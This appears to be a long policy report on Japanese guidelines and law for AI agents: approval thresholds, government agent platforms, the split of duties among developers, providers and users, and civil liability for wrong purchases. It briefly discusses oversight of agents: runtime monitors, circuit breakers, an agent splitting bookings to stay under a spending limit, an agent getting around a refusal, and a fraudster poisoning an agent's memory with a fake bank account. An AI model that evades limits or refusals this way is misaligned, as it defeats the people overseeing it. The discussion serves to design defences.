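With a refundable fare, a customer who notices the mistake before the deadline loses only a cancellation fee of, say, ¥500. If one customer in ten notices too late, the average loss on the ¥38,000 fare is 0.1 × ¥38,000 + 0.9 × ¥500, or ¥4,250. This is below ¥5,000, so the agent can book without asking. For the ¥47,000 fare, the average loss is ¥5,150, so asking is worthwhile. The break-even fare is ¥45,500, so the limit of ¥40,000 is slightly lower than it needs to be. The formula covers only the customer's money, so the airline can't use it to decide how to weigh the friend's privacy.

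The limit also lets the agent choose the ¥38,000 fare and finish the job without asking for approval, although the customer might have preferred to save ¥12,000 and give up the refund. The airline could address this by having the agent ask whenever a much cheaper option needs approval.

Suppose the agent does ask about the ¥26,000 fare. The customer sees the flights, the dates, the total price, a plain statement that there is no refund, and the reason for the proposal (it costs ¥12,000 less than the refundable ticket). The airline guarantees the price for 20 minutes, so the request expires then too. If the customer moves the return flight to the next day and the fare rises to ¥29,000, the software shows the new total and asks again.

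If the customer doesn't answer, the agent books nothing and tells them the offer has expired. The airline would do better not to have the agent book the ¥38,000 fare instead, even though it is within the agent's limit, because the customer was asked to choose between the two fares and hasn't.

The limit also has to apply to the total cost of everything the agent books for the trip. Otherwise the agent could buy the outward and return flights separately for ¥30,000 each, and neither purchase would exceed the limit even though together they cost ¥60,000.

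### The government's rules for its own agents

*行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), the Japanese government's guideline on buying and using generative AI, is binding for government information systems, whereas companies have only guidance. Officials adopted it in May 2025 and approved a revision on 12 June 2026. Under it, each ministry's Chief AI Officer assesses a project's risk with its planners and reports likely high-risk projects to an expert advisory board, according to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines*. The report must include the project's purpose, the measures against its risks and a plan for ensuring quality.

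The Digital Agency's March slides show how the agency wanted to judge risk in the revision. Officials would look at three things:

- whether a flaw in the AI's output could have serious effects, for example on people's rights, life or property, or on a company's business
- who uses the system, from staff of one ministry to the general public
- whether anyone judges the output before using it

Agents made the last of these more important. Until then, a project still counted as low risk if staff of a single ministry used its output without judging it, as long as the work had no serious effects. The agency proposed to rate all such unchecked use as high risk, because it could not yet generalise about what agents might do. The Chief AI Officer would still make the final decision on the rating.

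This is the closest thing to an official set of tiers, but it rates whole projects, so it can't be used to decide which of an agent's actions to hold for a human. The agency didn't propose specific measures for agents in March either. It brought agents under the system of consultation, reporting and advice, and wanted staff to report any agent they had made if nobody judges its output.

Officials have proposed a more specific rule, that a member of staff should confirm irreversible operations such as sending money, according to *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (Akinai [春夏冬], 2026). This would apply the test of reversibility directly to the agent's actions. It would also be much easier to implement in software than a general call for human judgment, since a programmer can list irreversible operations.

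Japan's ministries have begun using AI agents. The Digital Agency runs Gennai, a generative AI platform for civil servants, and *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026) sets out its plan for a trial with about 180,000 of them from May 2026. On 20 October the agency began to introduce Agent Chat, which carries out several tasks from one instruction and delivers the result as a file or document. A more powerful tool, Gennai Kobo, was due by about December. It can visit any website and carry out tens or hundreds of steps in sequence, including running commands and changing files.

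The agency published a safety standard for Gennai the same day. Akinai describes its main conditions for staff, who must check, judge, approve, correct, supervise or stop the AI's work at suitable stages. They may not copy output into official documents unless a member of staff has checked it, and they remain responsible for the final decision and its consequences. Before an agent changes important files, they should back them up, restrict which files it can reach and confirm what it is going to do. They should verify the result afterwards. With Gennai Kobo, they may not run anything they don't understand, and they must stop at once and report anything abnormal.

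Access depends on how much a tool can do. For Agent Chat, a user reads a pop-up with warnings and agrees to it. For Gennai Kobo, a user has to reach a certain standard, for instance in a literacy check, and get an administrator's confirmation. The agency's developers must also keep powers to a minimum and separate them, approve changes to the live system, and keep an audit trail that nobody can alter.

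These conditions cover much of the procedure for an approval request, and the ban on copying unchecked output is clear. But "suitable stages" leaves a civil servant with the same question the guidelines leave to a company. Le Fil IA's *Agents IA* (2026), a summary that AI wrote and nobody reviewed before publication, adds that important processing needs human approval and that users decide which of two risk levels applies. If that is right, the person who wants the task done also decides how risky it is, and someone in a hurry will be tempted to choose the lower level.

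The agency plans to release both tools as free open-source software around February 2027, under a licence that allows commercial use. It also recommends the standard as a model for local governments and private firms.

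## What falls to the model developer, the service provider and the company that uses the agent?

In Version 1.2, the two ministries recommend human judgment and least privilege for agents, but they don't make clear which company should do what. Their officials acknowledged this on 30 October 2026, when the review panel began work on the next version. They said the measures for agents were still basic and that the ministries had added them to older text about other kinds of AI without organizing them systematically, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026). The officials proposed a new list with separate tasks for AI developers, AI providers and AI business users.

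Without such a division, each company can assume that another has dealt with a problem. A software firm may deliver an agent with approval requests switched off because it expects customers to choose their own settings. The customer may then leave the settings alone because it expects the product to be safe on delivery.

### Who watches an agent while it runs?

In a footnote to Version 1.2, the ministries say that developers generally handle the model's technical interface, its inputs and outputs, and the infrastructure it runs on. Providers generally design what users see on screen and connect the system to a customer's existing software.

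The ministries divide responsibility for running the system less clearly. A developer maintains and improves the model after launch. A provider supports its customers' operations or runs the service itself, and a business user operates the system "as necessary". All three have some part in operation, so a company could read these descriptions and still not know who should notice when an agent goes wrong.

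Hayashi's request in February for real-time technical monitoring was about this gap. MIC's minutes record the reason: an agent may learn and optimise itself in use, and begin to behave in ways that nobody foresaw at the design stage. Hayashi used the term *runtime governance* for continuous oversight of this kind, which would look for both legal and ethical breaches. (An agent can also change without any retraining, because what it stores in memory affects what it does next.)

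Runtime monitoring can catch things that approval requests miss. If a purchasing agent may place orders below ¥10,000 without approval, it could place 40 orders of ¥9,000 in an hour without triggering a request. A simple counter would stop the agent because it usually places only three. Legal and ethical breaches are much harder to detect than unusual numbers. To spot a misleading e-mail to a supplier, the company would probably need a second AI model, which would sometimes miss a breach or block a harmless message.

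Fujimoto told Hayashi that the provider's role and responsibilities might grow too large if the ministries applied the three existing roles to agents. Fujimoto left open whether to separate out the work of running an agent within those roles or add a new role such as "AI operator" (AI運用者).

Hirano, the panel's chair, explained that changing these three roles would be hard. The guidelines have always had them, the AI Promotion Act presupposes them, and companies have organised their work around them, so a fundamental revision would affect the basis of Japan's AI governance. But Hirano accepted that the boundaries were becoming blurred and that the panel would have to look at them. Other members also had doubts, and the ministries' February slides include the opinion that the division may no longer reflect how companies work.

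A fourth role would be most useful where a separate contractor runs agents that it neither built nor sells. In other cases it might change little, because one company can already hold several roles. Many providers would become "provider and operator" and do the same work as before. A small firm might become an operator without realising it, by switching on an agent in its own office. Fujimoto's other option, a clear list of operating tasks within the three roles, seems better for now, and the October proposal is close to it.

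Both options leave open how often someone should check an agent. Hirano said this depends on the context, that a system which learns often needs more frequent audits, and that nobody has a clear answer yet.

### The October proposal

Officials put the proposal in Document 4-1 of the panel's 32nd meeting. They sorted the measures for agents into six groups:

- managing permissions and preventing misuse
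- controlling autonomous behaviour
- protecting the integrity of what an agent learns and remembers
- connecting safely to outside services and other agents
- ensuring safety
- designing systems and training people to prevent too much trust in AI

For three of the measures, 日本時事新聞 reports what each role would do:

| Measure | AI developer | AI provider | AI business user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Builds the model on the assumption that a person will be involved | Offers functions such as an approval request in a chat | Designs the approval procedure |
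| Least privilege | Limits the data that the model refers to | Keeps permissions for tools and interfaces to a minimum | Regularly checks whether the agent has exceeded its permissions |
| Stopping abnormal behaviour | Builds in a "circuit breaker" | Monitors the whole service | Sets out the steps to take, such as stopping the agent |

In December 2025, officials assigned human approval only to providers and business users. They were right to add developers later. A provider can hold an action outside the model, as a full approval request requires, but the agent also has to handle the wait. Only a developer can train the model to describe its plan accurately, resume the task where it left off, and accept a refusal without trying to get around it.

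The division of responsibility for least privilege is less convincing. A company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't know which files a customer will connect to it, so the provider often has to limit the data as well as the tools. The business user also needs to check whether the permissions are broader than the job requires, because proper enforcement by the provider only stops the agent from exceeding them. For example, an employee might have shared the payroll folder for a single task and forgotten to remove the agent's access.

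The officials use "circuit breaker" to mean a mechanism that detects abnormal behaviour and stops the system. A developer may notice a sudden flood of requests from one customer, but it usually can't see what the agent does in that customer's ordering system. The provider often can, so it should have a circuit breaker too. The business user needs written steps because an abrupt stop may leave work half done. For example, the agent may have sent an order without recording it, and an employee who doesn't know this will probably order the same goods again.

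### Accounts, memory and groups of agents

Officials also listed the management of accounts and credentials that belong to software, which security specialists call *non-human identities*. Kobayashi (小林啓倫, 2026), writing for the Japanese technology site ITmedia, says an agent needs the equivalent of an employee ID to show which agent is acting and a power of attorney to show what it may do on someone's behalf.

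Giving an agent its own account costs very little and avoids three problems with letting it log in as the owner, which many small firms would find easier. An agent using the owner's login would have all the owner's permissions, its actions would be logged as the owner's, and an employee could block it only by locking the owner out too.

The proposal also includes checking the reliability of data before it enters an agent's memory. Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier emails a purchasing agent a new bank account number. The agent stores the number and uses it three weeks later. Because the supplier and the amount are the usual ones, a monitor that looks only at the agent's current actions may well let the payment through. The company would do better to check the number by phoning the supplier when the email arrives, and to record where each stored fact came from.

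Where several agents work together, officials want companies to pay more attention to unified logs and incident reporting arrangements. If a manufacturer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent agree on the wrong quantity, each company's log may show only half of the conversation. A shared transaction number would let them match the two logs. Officials haven't decided how far to go with this, and asked the panel whether the next version should cover multi-agent systems.

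Another item is to clarify the respective responsibilities of humans and AI. According to METI's minutes, a member of its study group had asked on 5 March for basic principles on this boundary. The item can only mean dividing the work between them, because under current law any liability for an agent's acts falls on a person or company, as Matsushita points out in the JIPDEC report.

For physical AI, officials proposed emergency stop buttons, physical limits on movement, and safety devices that work independently of the software. These are more dependable than a circuit breaker inside a model because, for example, a steel barrier stops a robot arm whatever its software does.

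### The timetable for the next version

Officials say the document organizes ideas for that day's discussion and that its items and wording could still change. They asked members whether any of the measures would be too difficult to carry out and whether agents should have their own chapter. Companies can use the list as an early checklist, but none of it is in the guidelines yet.

The panel will discuss draft wording at one or two more meetings, and officials will then ask members for written opinions. They plan to take the new version to the AI Network Society Promotion Council in early March 2027 and publish it in late March. According to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026), officials are developing the measures alongside the working group's new risk classification. A late change to the classification could therefore also affect the tasks for each role.

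Officials also plan to make the guidelines easier to use by shortening the seven-page introduction and moving the company case studies into a separate volume. Most of the current cases come from technology companies and from developers or providers, so officials want more from other industries, small businesses and companies that only use AI. The division of responsibilities may also extend to the public sector. The Digital Agency told the October meeting that it would consider adopting the new text on agents in the government's own guideline where necessary.

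### A small manufacturer's purchasing agent

An invented case shows how the division might work. A metal-parts maker with 30 employees uses an agent that orders steel after reading stock levels and suppliers' e-mails. A Japanese software firm built and sells the agent, using a model it rents from a foreign company. The parts maker has no IT department, so its office manager looks after the computers.

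The foreign company is the developer, the software firm is the provider and the manufacturer is the business user. If the software firm fine-tunes the model, for instance by training it further on Japanese purchase orders, it also becomes a developer. Version 1.2 made this clearer, which Sakuma, a panel member, welcomed in February because companies had often been unsure which role they had. But Sakuma also pointed out that developers range from those who build a foundation model to those who only fine-tune one, and that they can't all take the same measures, partly because they have different information. The software firm can improve how the model reads an order form, but it can't inspect the original training data or build a circuit breaker into a model that runs on someone else's computers.

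The October list has many tasks for business users, including regular checks of logs and permissions, procedures for passing problems upwards, and staff training. The manufacturer could do part of each:

| Task | What the manufacturer can do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Design the approval procedure | Decide who approves orders, above what amount, and who takes over during holidays | An approval function with adjustable limits |
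| Check permissions | Choose which folders and accounts to connect, and disconnect old ones | A readable list of everything the agent can reach |
| Check logs | Compare a few orders each week with deliveries and invoices | Logs in plain Japanese that go back far enough |
| Prepare for a stop | Write down who stops the agent and how to order by telephone meanwhile | A stop button, and an alert when the provider's monitoring finds a problem |
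| Train staff | Show them typical mistakes from the company's own orders | Information about the agent's known weaknesses |

The manufacturer is well placed to do its part because its office manager may see at once that the factory never needs five tonnes of a certain steel, while the software firm sees only a valid order and the foreign developer sees only text. If the agent has its own account in the ordering system, the office manager can also disable that account without waiting for the software firm.

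However, the manufacturer can't tell on its own when the model has changed. Suppose it raises the agent's spending limit after six months without a mistake, and the foreign developer then replaces the model. The good record belongs to the old model, and the new one may interpret delivery dates differently. The developer has to tell the software firm about the change, and the firm should test the new model on past orders and inform the manufacturer. The manufacturer can then lower the limit for a few weeks. If either company fails to report the change, the manufacturer will keep relying on the old model's record.

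NACS, a Japanese association of consumer specialists, made a similar request in its January 2026 comments on MIC's separate draft guideline on AI security. It wanted developers and providers to share safety information in a common format, and to work out how to inform users when they find a problem in an underlying system. NACS was thinking of consumers, but a manufacturer with 30 employees can hardly examine a foreign model any better than a consumer can.

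The ministries ask companies in all three roles to cooperate. But the guidance is voluntary, so they can't make a foreign developer send notices of model changes, and neither Japanese company is likely to have much bargaining power. The software firm can choose a developer that announces changes early or, if the developer allows it, keep using an older version of the model while testing the new one. The manufacturer can ask before it buys whether it will receive such notices, and go to another supplier if not.

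Some protection may come from a company outside this chain. From February 2027, Google will require AI agents to use a dedicated entry point to reach Gmail and its file service Drive, according to GameBusiness.jp's *GmailやDriveを操作するAIは「専用の入り口」経由が必須に* (2026). Google will limit agents' permissions there, apply rules against data leaks, and require a person to confirm before an agent sends an e-mail or changes who can see a file. If the manufacturer's agent orders steel through Gmail, this confirmation could catch a mistake even if the software firm forgot to add its own confirmation step.

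In this case Google runs the service on which the agent acts. It didn't build the model or sell the agent, so the three roles don't clearly cover it. Its check could also duplicate the software firm's approval request, making the office manager approve every order twice. The software firm should check for this during setup and arrange for one of the two requests to show the full order.

The software firm has the most to do in this case because it has to make up for a developer it doesn't control and a customer that can't read technical logs. Fujimoto worried about this burden in February. But the manufacturer would struggle to take on much more. 日本時事新聞 comments that the business user's tasks seem to assume a large company's IT department, and suggests that the next version could separate minimum measures from desirable ones according to a user's size.

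That would help, but safe default settings would probably help more. If the software firm has 200 customers like this one, it can make approval requests, limited permissions and readable logs the default for all of them. Otherwise each customer's office manager has to work out the right settings alone, and some won't find them.

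## Must companies follow the guidelines, and who is liable when an agent goes wrong?

The guidelines are soft law, so companies can ignore their advice on human judgment without breaking a rule or being fined. News reports that Japan will "require" a human decision overstate what the two ministries did. If a company's agent harms someone, ordinary Japanese law still determines who pays, and a judge may consider what precautions a careful company would have taken.

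### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. The Act deals mainly with the government's tasks, such as drawing up a national AI plan. One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), in *日本のAI法制*, says that in effect only Article 7 of the Act's 28 articles addresses companies.

Article 7 asks businesses that use AI to cooperate with national and local government measures. Under Article 16, the government collects information, analyses cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and responds with guidance or advice. Neither article carries a penalty (日本時事新聞, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, 2026).

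Suppose hundreds of customers complain about wrong bookings by airline G's agent. Officials could ask the airline what happened and advise it to add approval requests, but the Act gives them no power to order it to do so. The airline might not answer. A government working group noted in November 2026 that some businesses, which it didn't name, had refused to cooperate with surveys under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞.

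On 19 December 2025, the cabinet-level Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters adopted a further guideline based on Article 13. The *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) lists elements that everyone, from companies to ordinary citizens, should consider, and encourages voluntary efforts. It deliberately gives no single standard of what is appropriate. Under the guideline, businesses should manage risks throughout an AI system's life, tell users about its limits, prevent unintended operations and prepare for failures with a business continuity plan.

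Under the Article 13 guideline, the scope and conditions for using AI should also be "subject to a final decision made by a human". On this wording, a person decides what the AI may do but doesn't necessarily approve each action. For example, an airline that lets its agent book refundable fares up to ¥40,000 has already made such a decision. This wording is much looser than the February line about making human judgment mandatory.

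The headquarters tells businesses to use other domestic guidelines too, and wants ministries to keep those consistent with its own. According to MIC's minutes, Hirano, the chair of the review panel, told members in February that the government had assured parliament that existing guidelines would remain in effect under the Act. Following them is arguably part of the cooperation called for in Article 7, but even then nobody can enforce it.

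### A stricter law for a different problem

The government is now reviewing the Act. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, told ministers on 22 October 2026 to proceed with the review, as the Prime Minister's Office (2026) reported in *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議*. Its working group first met on 28 October and produced an outline on 18 November.

In an earlier draft, officials sorted cases into four categories, based on whether the AI exceeds a certain level of performance and whether the risk belongs to a specified group. 日本時事新聞 reports that they saw a strong need for binding law only where a high-performance AI poses a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three categories.

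The November outline keeps this approach. The specified risks are that someone misuses AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, or that an AI behaves unexpectedly and seriously disrupts society. Providers of AI that could pose these risks would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. According to 日本時事新聞, a provider would be penalized for ignoring a government order or demand for a report, but not for the unsafe conduct itself. The rules would also cover foreign providers if people in Japan use their services to a certain extent.

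Such a law would not cover the airline's wrong bookings or most purchases by the small metal-parts maker's agent. Even if that agent runs on a very powerful model, the duties would fall on the model's provider. The working group is wary of imposing the same duties on a company that only builds someone else's AI into its product. An agent's failure could count as unexpected behaviour, but to be covered it would have to cause far more disruption than a mistaken order for a few tonnes of steel.

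The outline does not specify the performance threshold, the size of the penalties or the date of a bill. But it explicitly opposes regulating the development or use of AI as such, so the advice on human judgment will probably remain voluntary.

### How voluntary advice can gain force

The clearest documented example of an industry standard adopting the guidelines is in finance. Ochiai, a member of the review panel, said in February that the Center for Financial Industry Information Systems (FISC) had adopted part of the guidelines in its security standards, which Japanese financial institutions use for their computer systems. A bank may therefore be following the ministries' advice without having read their guidelines. But Ochiai was speaking six weeks before Version 1.2 came out, and the minutes don't say which parts FISC adopted, so his statement doesn't show that banks must now have a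 person approve what an agent does.

**The binding rules for public procurement are in a separate document.** A government can require suppliers to meet a standard or lose the contract. Japan's ministries already have to follow the Digital Agency's guideline on generative AI, which MIC's *行政通則法AI利活用ガイドライン（仮称）の方向性について* (2026) lists separately from the guidelines for business. A software firm that sells an agent to a ministry therefore has to satisfy the Digital Agency's rules first.

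Procurement rules may become stricter. On 2 October 2026, an expert panel at the Digital Agency began discussing how the government should buy IT systems now that suppliers use generative AI. Its topics include AI governance, and it plans seven meetings and an interim report by March 2027, 日本時事新聞 reports. In October, Governor Muraoka of Yamaguchi Prefecture asked the national government for safety standards and a way to check agents from development to use, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026).

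**Companies already use the guidelines when they write contracts.** A draft of the official handbook, *活用の手引き* (2026), lists this among the uses that companies reported to the ministries. If the parts maker's contract says that its purchasing agent will follow Version 1.2, the software firm takes on a duty that the ministries did not impose. The parts maker could then claim for breach of contract if the agent had no way of involving a person.

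It would be better off with a more precise clause, however. The two companies could argue about whether an evening review of orders is a mechanism that "incorporates" human judgment, but a clause that bars the agent from placing an order above ¥100,000 until the office manager approves it would leave little room for dispute. METI has separate contract guidelines and a February 2025 contract checklist for deciding what such clauses should cover.

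**How the guidelines will affect court cases is still uncertain.** Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently violates another person's rights must pay for the damage. Judges decide what counts as negligent, and they could treat the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company does. One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies not to conclude that they can do nothing because there is no binding rule. It argues that the Article 13 guideline and Version 1.2 form a practical code of conduct on matters the Act doesn't cover.

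In August 2025, METI officials listed the unclear relationship between the guidelines and liability as a problem in *AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 事務局説明資料* (2025), their slides for a study group on liability. They feared that this uncertainty might lead companies to neglect governance. There are still very few court decisions on the question.

A judge would also have good reason not to give one line of the guidelines too much weight, since the advice on agents is only in the optional appendix. A company that replaced approval requests with strict spending limits and a 24-hour cancellation period could argue that it had reached the same goal in another way. It would be in a much stronger position than a company that had read the warnings about unwanted orders and done nothing.

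### How many companies use the guidelines?

In the ministries' survey for fiscal 2025, 81% of respondents had heard of the guidelines and 46% used them. The share reporting company-wide use rose from 19% the year before to 35%. According to MIC's minutes, most users drew on the guidelines to write internal rules or analyse risks.

These figures describe members of IT industry associations, so they probably overstate how well Japanese companies in general know the guidelines. A metal-parts maker with 30 employees, for example, is unlikely to belong to such an association. If the first two percentages are shares of the same group, more than a third of these respondents knew of the guidelines but didn't use them.

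"Use" is also vague. Fujimoto, the MIC official, told Ochiai that the survey had not defined the word and that respondents had judged for themselves. Fujimoto guessed that people had answered "yes" if they recognised one of the purposes listed in a separate question. Someone who had once looked up a definition could also have answered "yes". Ochiai thought the survey might also miss some users, because a bank that follows the FISC standards may not realise that it is using the guidelines. The ministries may define "use" in a later survey.

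SoftBank told the panel that it uses the guidelines much more extensively. It bases its internal AI rules on them, checks the risks of AI projects against them, and uses them in internal audits and staff training. Its employees may therefore have to follow advice that is voluntary for the company. But SoftBank is one of Japan's largest technology companies and builds its own language models, so its example is weak evidence of what smaller firms do.

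### AI that assists and AI that takes a person's place

METI published its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) on 9 April 2026, nine days after Version 1.2. It is no more binding than the guidelines. The study group behind it set out to apply existing ideas such as negligence to AI without changing them. One objection at the group's first meeting was that lawyers might read the word 準則 ("rules") in the proposed title as meaning norms that apply in court, according to METI's *第１回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025). METI chose 手引き ("guide" or "handbook") instead.

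The guide is mainly about harm to third parties, who often have no contract with anyone involved. According to METI's summary slides, uncertainty about liability has discouraged companies from using AI, and METI expects the guide to make liability more predictable. Shirane and Yasuda (2026) write in their law firm's summary that the guide's main distinction is between AI that assists a person and AI that people rely on in place of a person.

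With *assistive AI*, a person is supposed to make the final judgment or take the final action. METI's examples include software that plans delivery routes and software that helps lawyers. The user owes the same care as without AI. In one of METI's cases, a clothing company uses an AI-generated picture in its main advertisement without noticing that it closely resembles a nationally famous entertainer. The company would probably be negligent, because it should have checked the picture. The developer would probably not be liable, although developers and providers have to explain the limits and serious risks of their products.

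The provider supplies *relied-on AI* on the understanding that it will replace some human judgment or action. The user therefore has to set up a sound process around the AI and run it properly, rather than check every result. The developer and provider have to meet a higher standard, because the user builds its work on the AI's output.

METI illustrates this with a company that inspects handbags by X-ray. An AI checks the images first and passes the uncertain ones to human inspectors, which makes the service faster and more accurate than human inspection alone. In a very rare case, the AI misses the tip of a cutter blade in a bag, and the blade injures a customer. A court would ask whether the inspection company had chosen the right images for human review, used experienced reviewers, and checked whether the model was getting worse over time. If it had done all this properly, the company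 would probably not be liable for the single miss. The developer would have to show that it had made such misses as rare as possible and explained where a person was needed.

A company can't get the lighter duty simply by announcing that it relies on its AI. According to Shirane and Yasuda, METI sets two conditions:

- There has to be a real need to leave the judgment to AI, for example because people couldn't handle the volume or react in time.
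- The AI has to be as accurate and safe as society expects. If it takes over a person's job, it should usually do the work at least as well as an ordinary person would.

### What an approval step changes

METI says agents can fall on either side of the distinction. PwC (2026), whose lawyers wrote about agents of the relied-on kind, recommends the guide to companies considering agents because it suggests how to reduce the risk of having to pay damages.

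The first condition alone separates two of the agents discussed earlier. If the parts maker's agent prepares 12 steel orders a week and the office manager takes two minutes to read each one, checking them all takes 24 minutes a week. The company would struggle to show that it needed to leave the decision to software, and if an unchecked order harmed someone, a court could well expect the care that a person would have taken. At two minutes each, reading the 400 e-mails that Company Z's sales agent writes each day would take more than 13 hours. Z has a much better case for relying on its agent, provided it can show that the e-mails contain no more errors than its employees' did.

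If the agent waits for approval before every action, it looks like assistive AI. The approver then owes the usual care, however quickly they click. Suppose the office manager approves an order for a chemical that the factory isn't allowed to store, and a neighbour suffers harm. The parts maker could hardly blame the agent, since a person had the chance to stop the order. The software firm could point to the approval in its defence.

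Approval requests may therefore protect the provider more than the user. This gives a software firm a reason to ask for approval too often, even for trivial actions, so that the customer has always agreed to whatever went wrong. The defence should have limits, because under METI's guide a provider still has to explain serious risks, and may have to design against them if users can't easily foresee or control what the AI does. For example, a provider would have a poor defence if its approval screen showed a product code instead of the chemical's name.

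With relied-on AI, a court would examine approval as part of the process. The handbag inspectors didn't have to look at every image, but they had to choose sensibly which ones to look at. Similarly, Company Z could let its agent send routine e-mails but hold those offering a discount above 20% for approval. It would then need to show why it set the limit there and that it lowered the limit when errors increased.

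METI's guide doesn't cover some of the situations that make agents complicated. Shirane and Yasuda point out that it leaves out AI that one company develops and another provides, as well as open-source AI. The parts maker's agent, with its foreign model and Japanese software firm, is an example of the first. Shirane and Yasuda expect that highly automated systems will need to be assessed individually, and courts will make the final decision.

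The injured person also has to prove negligence or a defect, although the companies hold most of the evidence and it may take a specialist to understand it. If one of the companies is abroad, the parties may first have to argue about which country's courts should hear the case and which country's laws apply. A complete log of the approval requests would help show whether each party had been careful.

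### The ¥50,000 earphones

METI's guide offers little help when an agent buys the wrong thing, because the first question is then whether there is a valid contract. A government expert panel took this up on 24 November 2026. Its officials presented a case with four parties, which 日本時事新聞 describes:

- Company A developed an ordering function.
- Company B offers consumers a shopping agent that uses it.
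- C, a consumer, asks the agent for one pair of earphones for no more than ¥20,000 and has authorised it to pay.
- Shop D accepts the agent's order for a pair that costs ¥50,000.

The officials gave examples of what the first three should do, but didn't say who should pay. A should design its function properly, B should design and explain its service properly, and C should manage accounts and permissions and check individual purchases.

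If C had sent a friend to the shop, the Civil Code would give a fairly clear answer. The friend would be C's representative, and under Article 99 a purchase made within the friend's authority and openly on C's behalf would bind C directly. If the friend went beyond that authority, Article 110 could still bind C, provided the shop had good reason to believe the friend was allowed to make the purchase. But an AI can't hold legal rights or duties, so it isn't a representative in this sense. A court could at most apply the two articles by analogy.

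C would probably have to pay on that analogy. D saw a valid account and a working payment method, but nothing about a budget. C chose to use the agent and was in a better position than D to limit its card to ¥20,000.

C could reply that the order was a mistake. Article 95 of the Civil Code lets people cancel a contract because of an important mistake, but normally not if they were grossly negligent. A 2001 law on electronic consumer contracts removes that exception for many online purchases by consumers, unless the shop asked them to confirm the order. Its drafters were thinking of people who click the wrong button. If the agent clicked "confirm", D could say that it had asked for confirmation, and C could reply that no human had seen the request. It isn't clear whether the law covers an order placed by software.

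D would bear the loss if there was no valid sale. It would have to refund the ¥50,000 and take back the earphones, perhaps opened and no longer saleable as new. This seems unfair to a shop that did nothing wrong. The result would be fairer if the agent had told D about the ¥20,000 limit and D's system had ignored it, since D would then have had no good reason to think that C agreed.

B has a contract with C and promised a service that follows instructions. A few lines of code comparing the price with the budget would have stopped the order, so B would struggle to argue that the mistake was unavoidable. C might still have to pay D and then claim compensation from B. The claim would probably be for ¥30,000 or less, because C has the earphones and may be able to sell them. B's terms of service may limit what it owes, but under the Consumer Contract Act a business can't exclude all liability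 to consumers for its own breach of contract.

A may have no contract with C. If A's function dropped the budget before sending the order, B could try to recover its loss from A under their contract. C would have to rely on the general law of negligence and prove a fault in software it has never seen.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on what each party knew. The following assessments are inferences from existing law, and the panel hasn't endorsed them.

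| What happened | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| D saw a valid payment and no budget | C at first, with a claim against B |
| The agent told D about the ¥20,000 limit | D, because it had no good reason to accept the order |
| C approved a screen showing ¥50,000 | C |
| C approved a screen wrongly showing ¥20,000 | B in the end, although C may have to pay D first |
| A's function removed the budget from the order | B towards C, with a claim against A |

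An approval request would make this case much simpler. Maruyama, a professor of civil and consumer law at Keio University, told a government council in October that if a person always confirms before an agent makes a contract or a payment, the transaction fits the existing legal framework of human decisions. Confirmation would also reassure users. But Maruyama said it doesn't suit transactions that need speed. For those, 日本時事新聞 reports, Maruyama wanted conditions in which an AI can assess contract terms without being deceived, and designs that let another AI control one that has run amok.

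This is a stronger legal argument for approval requests than anything in Version 1.2. The ministries recommend human judgment to prevent harm, but Maruyama's reason applies even if the person prevents none. If C carelessly approves the ¥50,000 earphones, it is still clear that C made the decision. Making C bear the loss may be unfair, though, particularly if B's agent has asked for 50 approvals that day.

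### What the panel still has to settle

Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, said at the meeting that the aim was a framework without "a vacuum of responsibility" (Jiji Press, 2026, *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*). The law is just as unclear when an agent fails to act, for example by not cancelling a hotel booking.

The panel of 12 experts has to consider whose intention an agent's contract expresses, whether the contract is valid if the agent departed from its instructions, and how to balance the protection of buyers and sellers. It will also look at deals between two AIs, insurance, accident investigations, and the identification and logs needed to find out what happened.

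Another question is whether the Product Liability Act could apply. The Act makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even without proof of negligence, but it covers only movable goods. A warehouse robot would count as a product, but a shopping agent that exists only as software normally would not.

The panel scheduled its second meeting for 3 December, and no outcome had appeared in the news by 5 December. This month it wants to settle a basic approach to its other subject, the tasks that the law reserves for licensed people. Its work on responsibility will take longer and should feed into a report around June 2027.

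Until then, companies can settle part of the matter themselves. B could promise in its terms of service to refund any amount above the customer's budget. That would cost B ¥30,000 in the earphone case, so B would have a good reason to write the few lines of code that check the price.

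## Does asking a human prevent mistakes?

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions will prevent some mistakes. But recent studies suggest that even experienced people miss faults that leave no visible sign, and usage data show that many users turn approval off as they get to know a product. Approval also can't prevent mistakes in actions the agent takes without asking.

### The case for asking

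A reviewer can stop a harmful action before it happens, so even a mediocre reviewer is worth having when the action can't be undone. If an agent tries to delete the only copy of a customer's records ten times a year, a reviewer who blocks half of these attempts saves five sets of records.

Approval also puts a named person in charge. In Version 1.2, the two ministries ask each company to appoint someone responsible for its accountability. An approval log extends this to individual decisions. People may also check more carefully when they have something at stake. *人間中心の意思決定支援AI*, computer scientist Yukino Baba's (2026) tutorial slides on AI-assisted decisions, describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people looked for the exit of a maze with an AI's help. They accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when a correct answer earned them a larger bonus.

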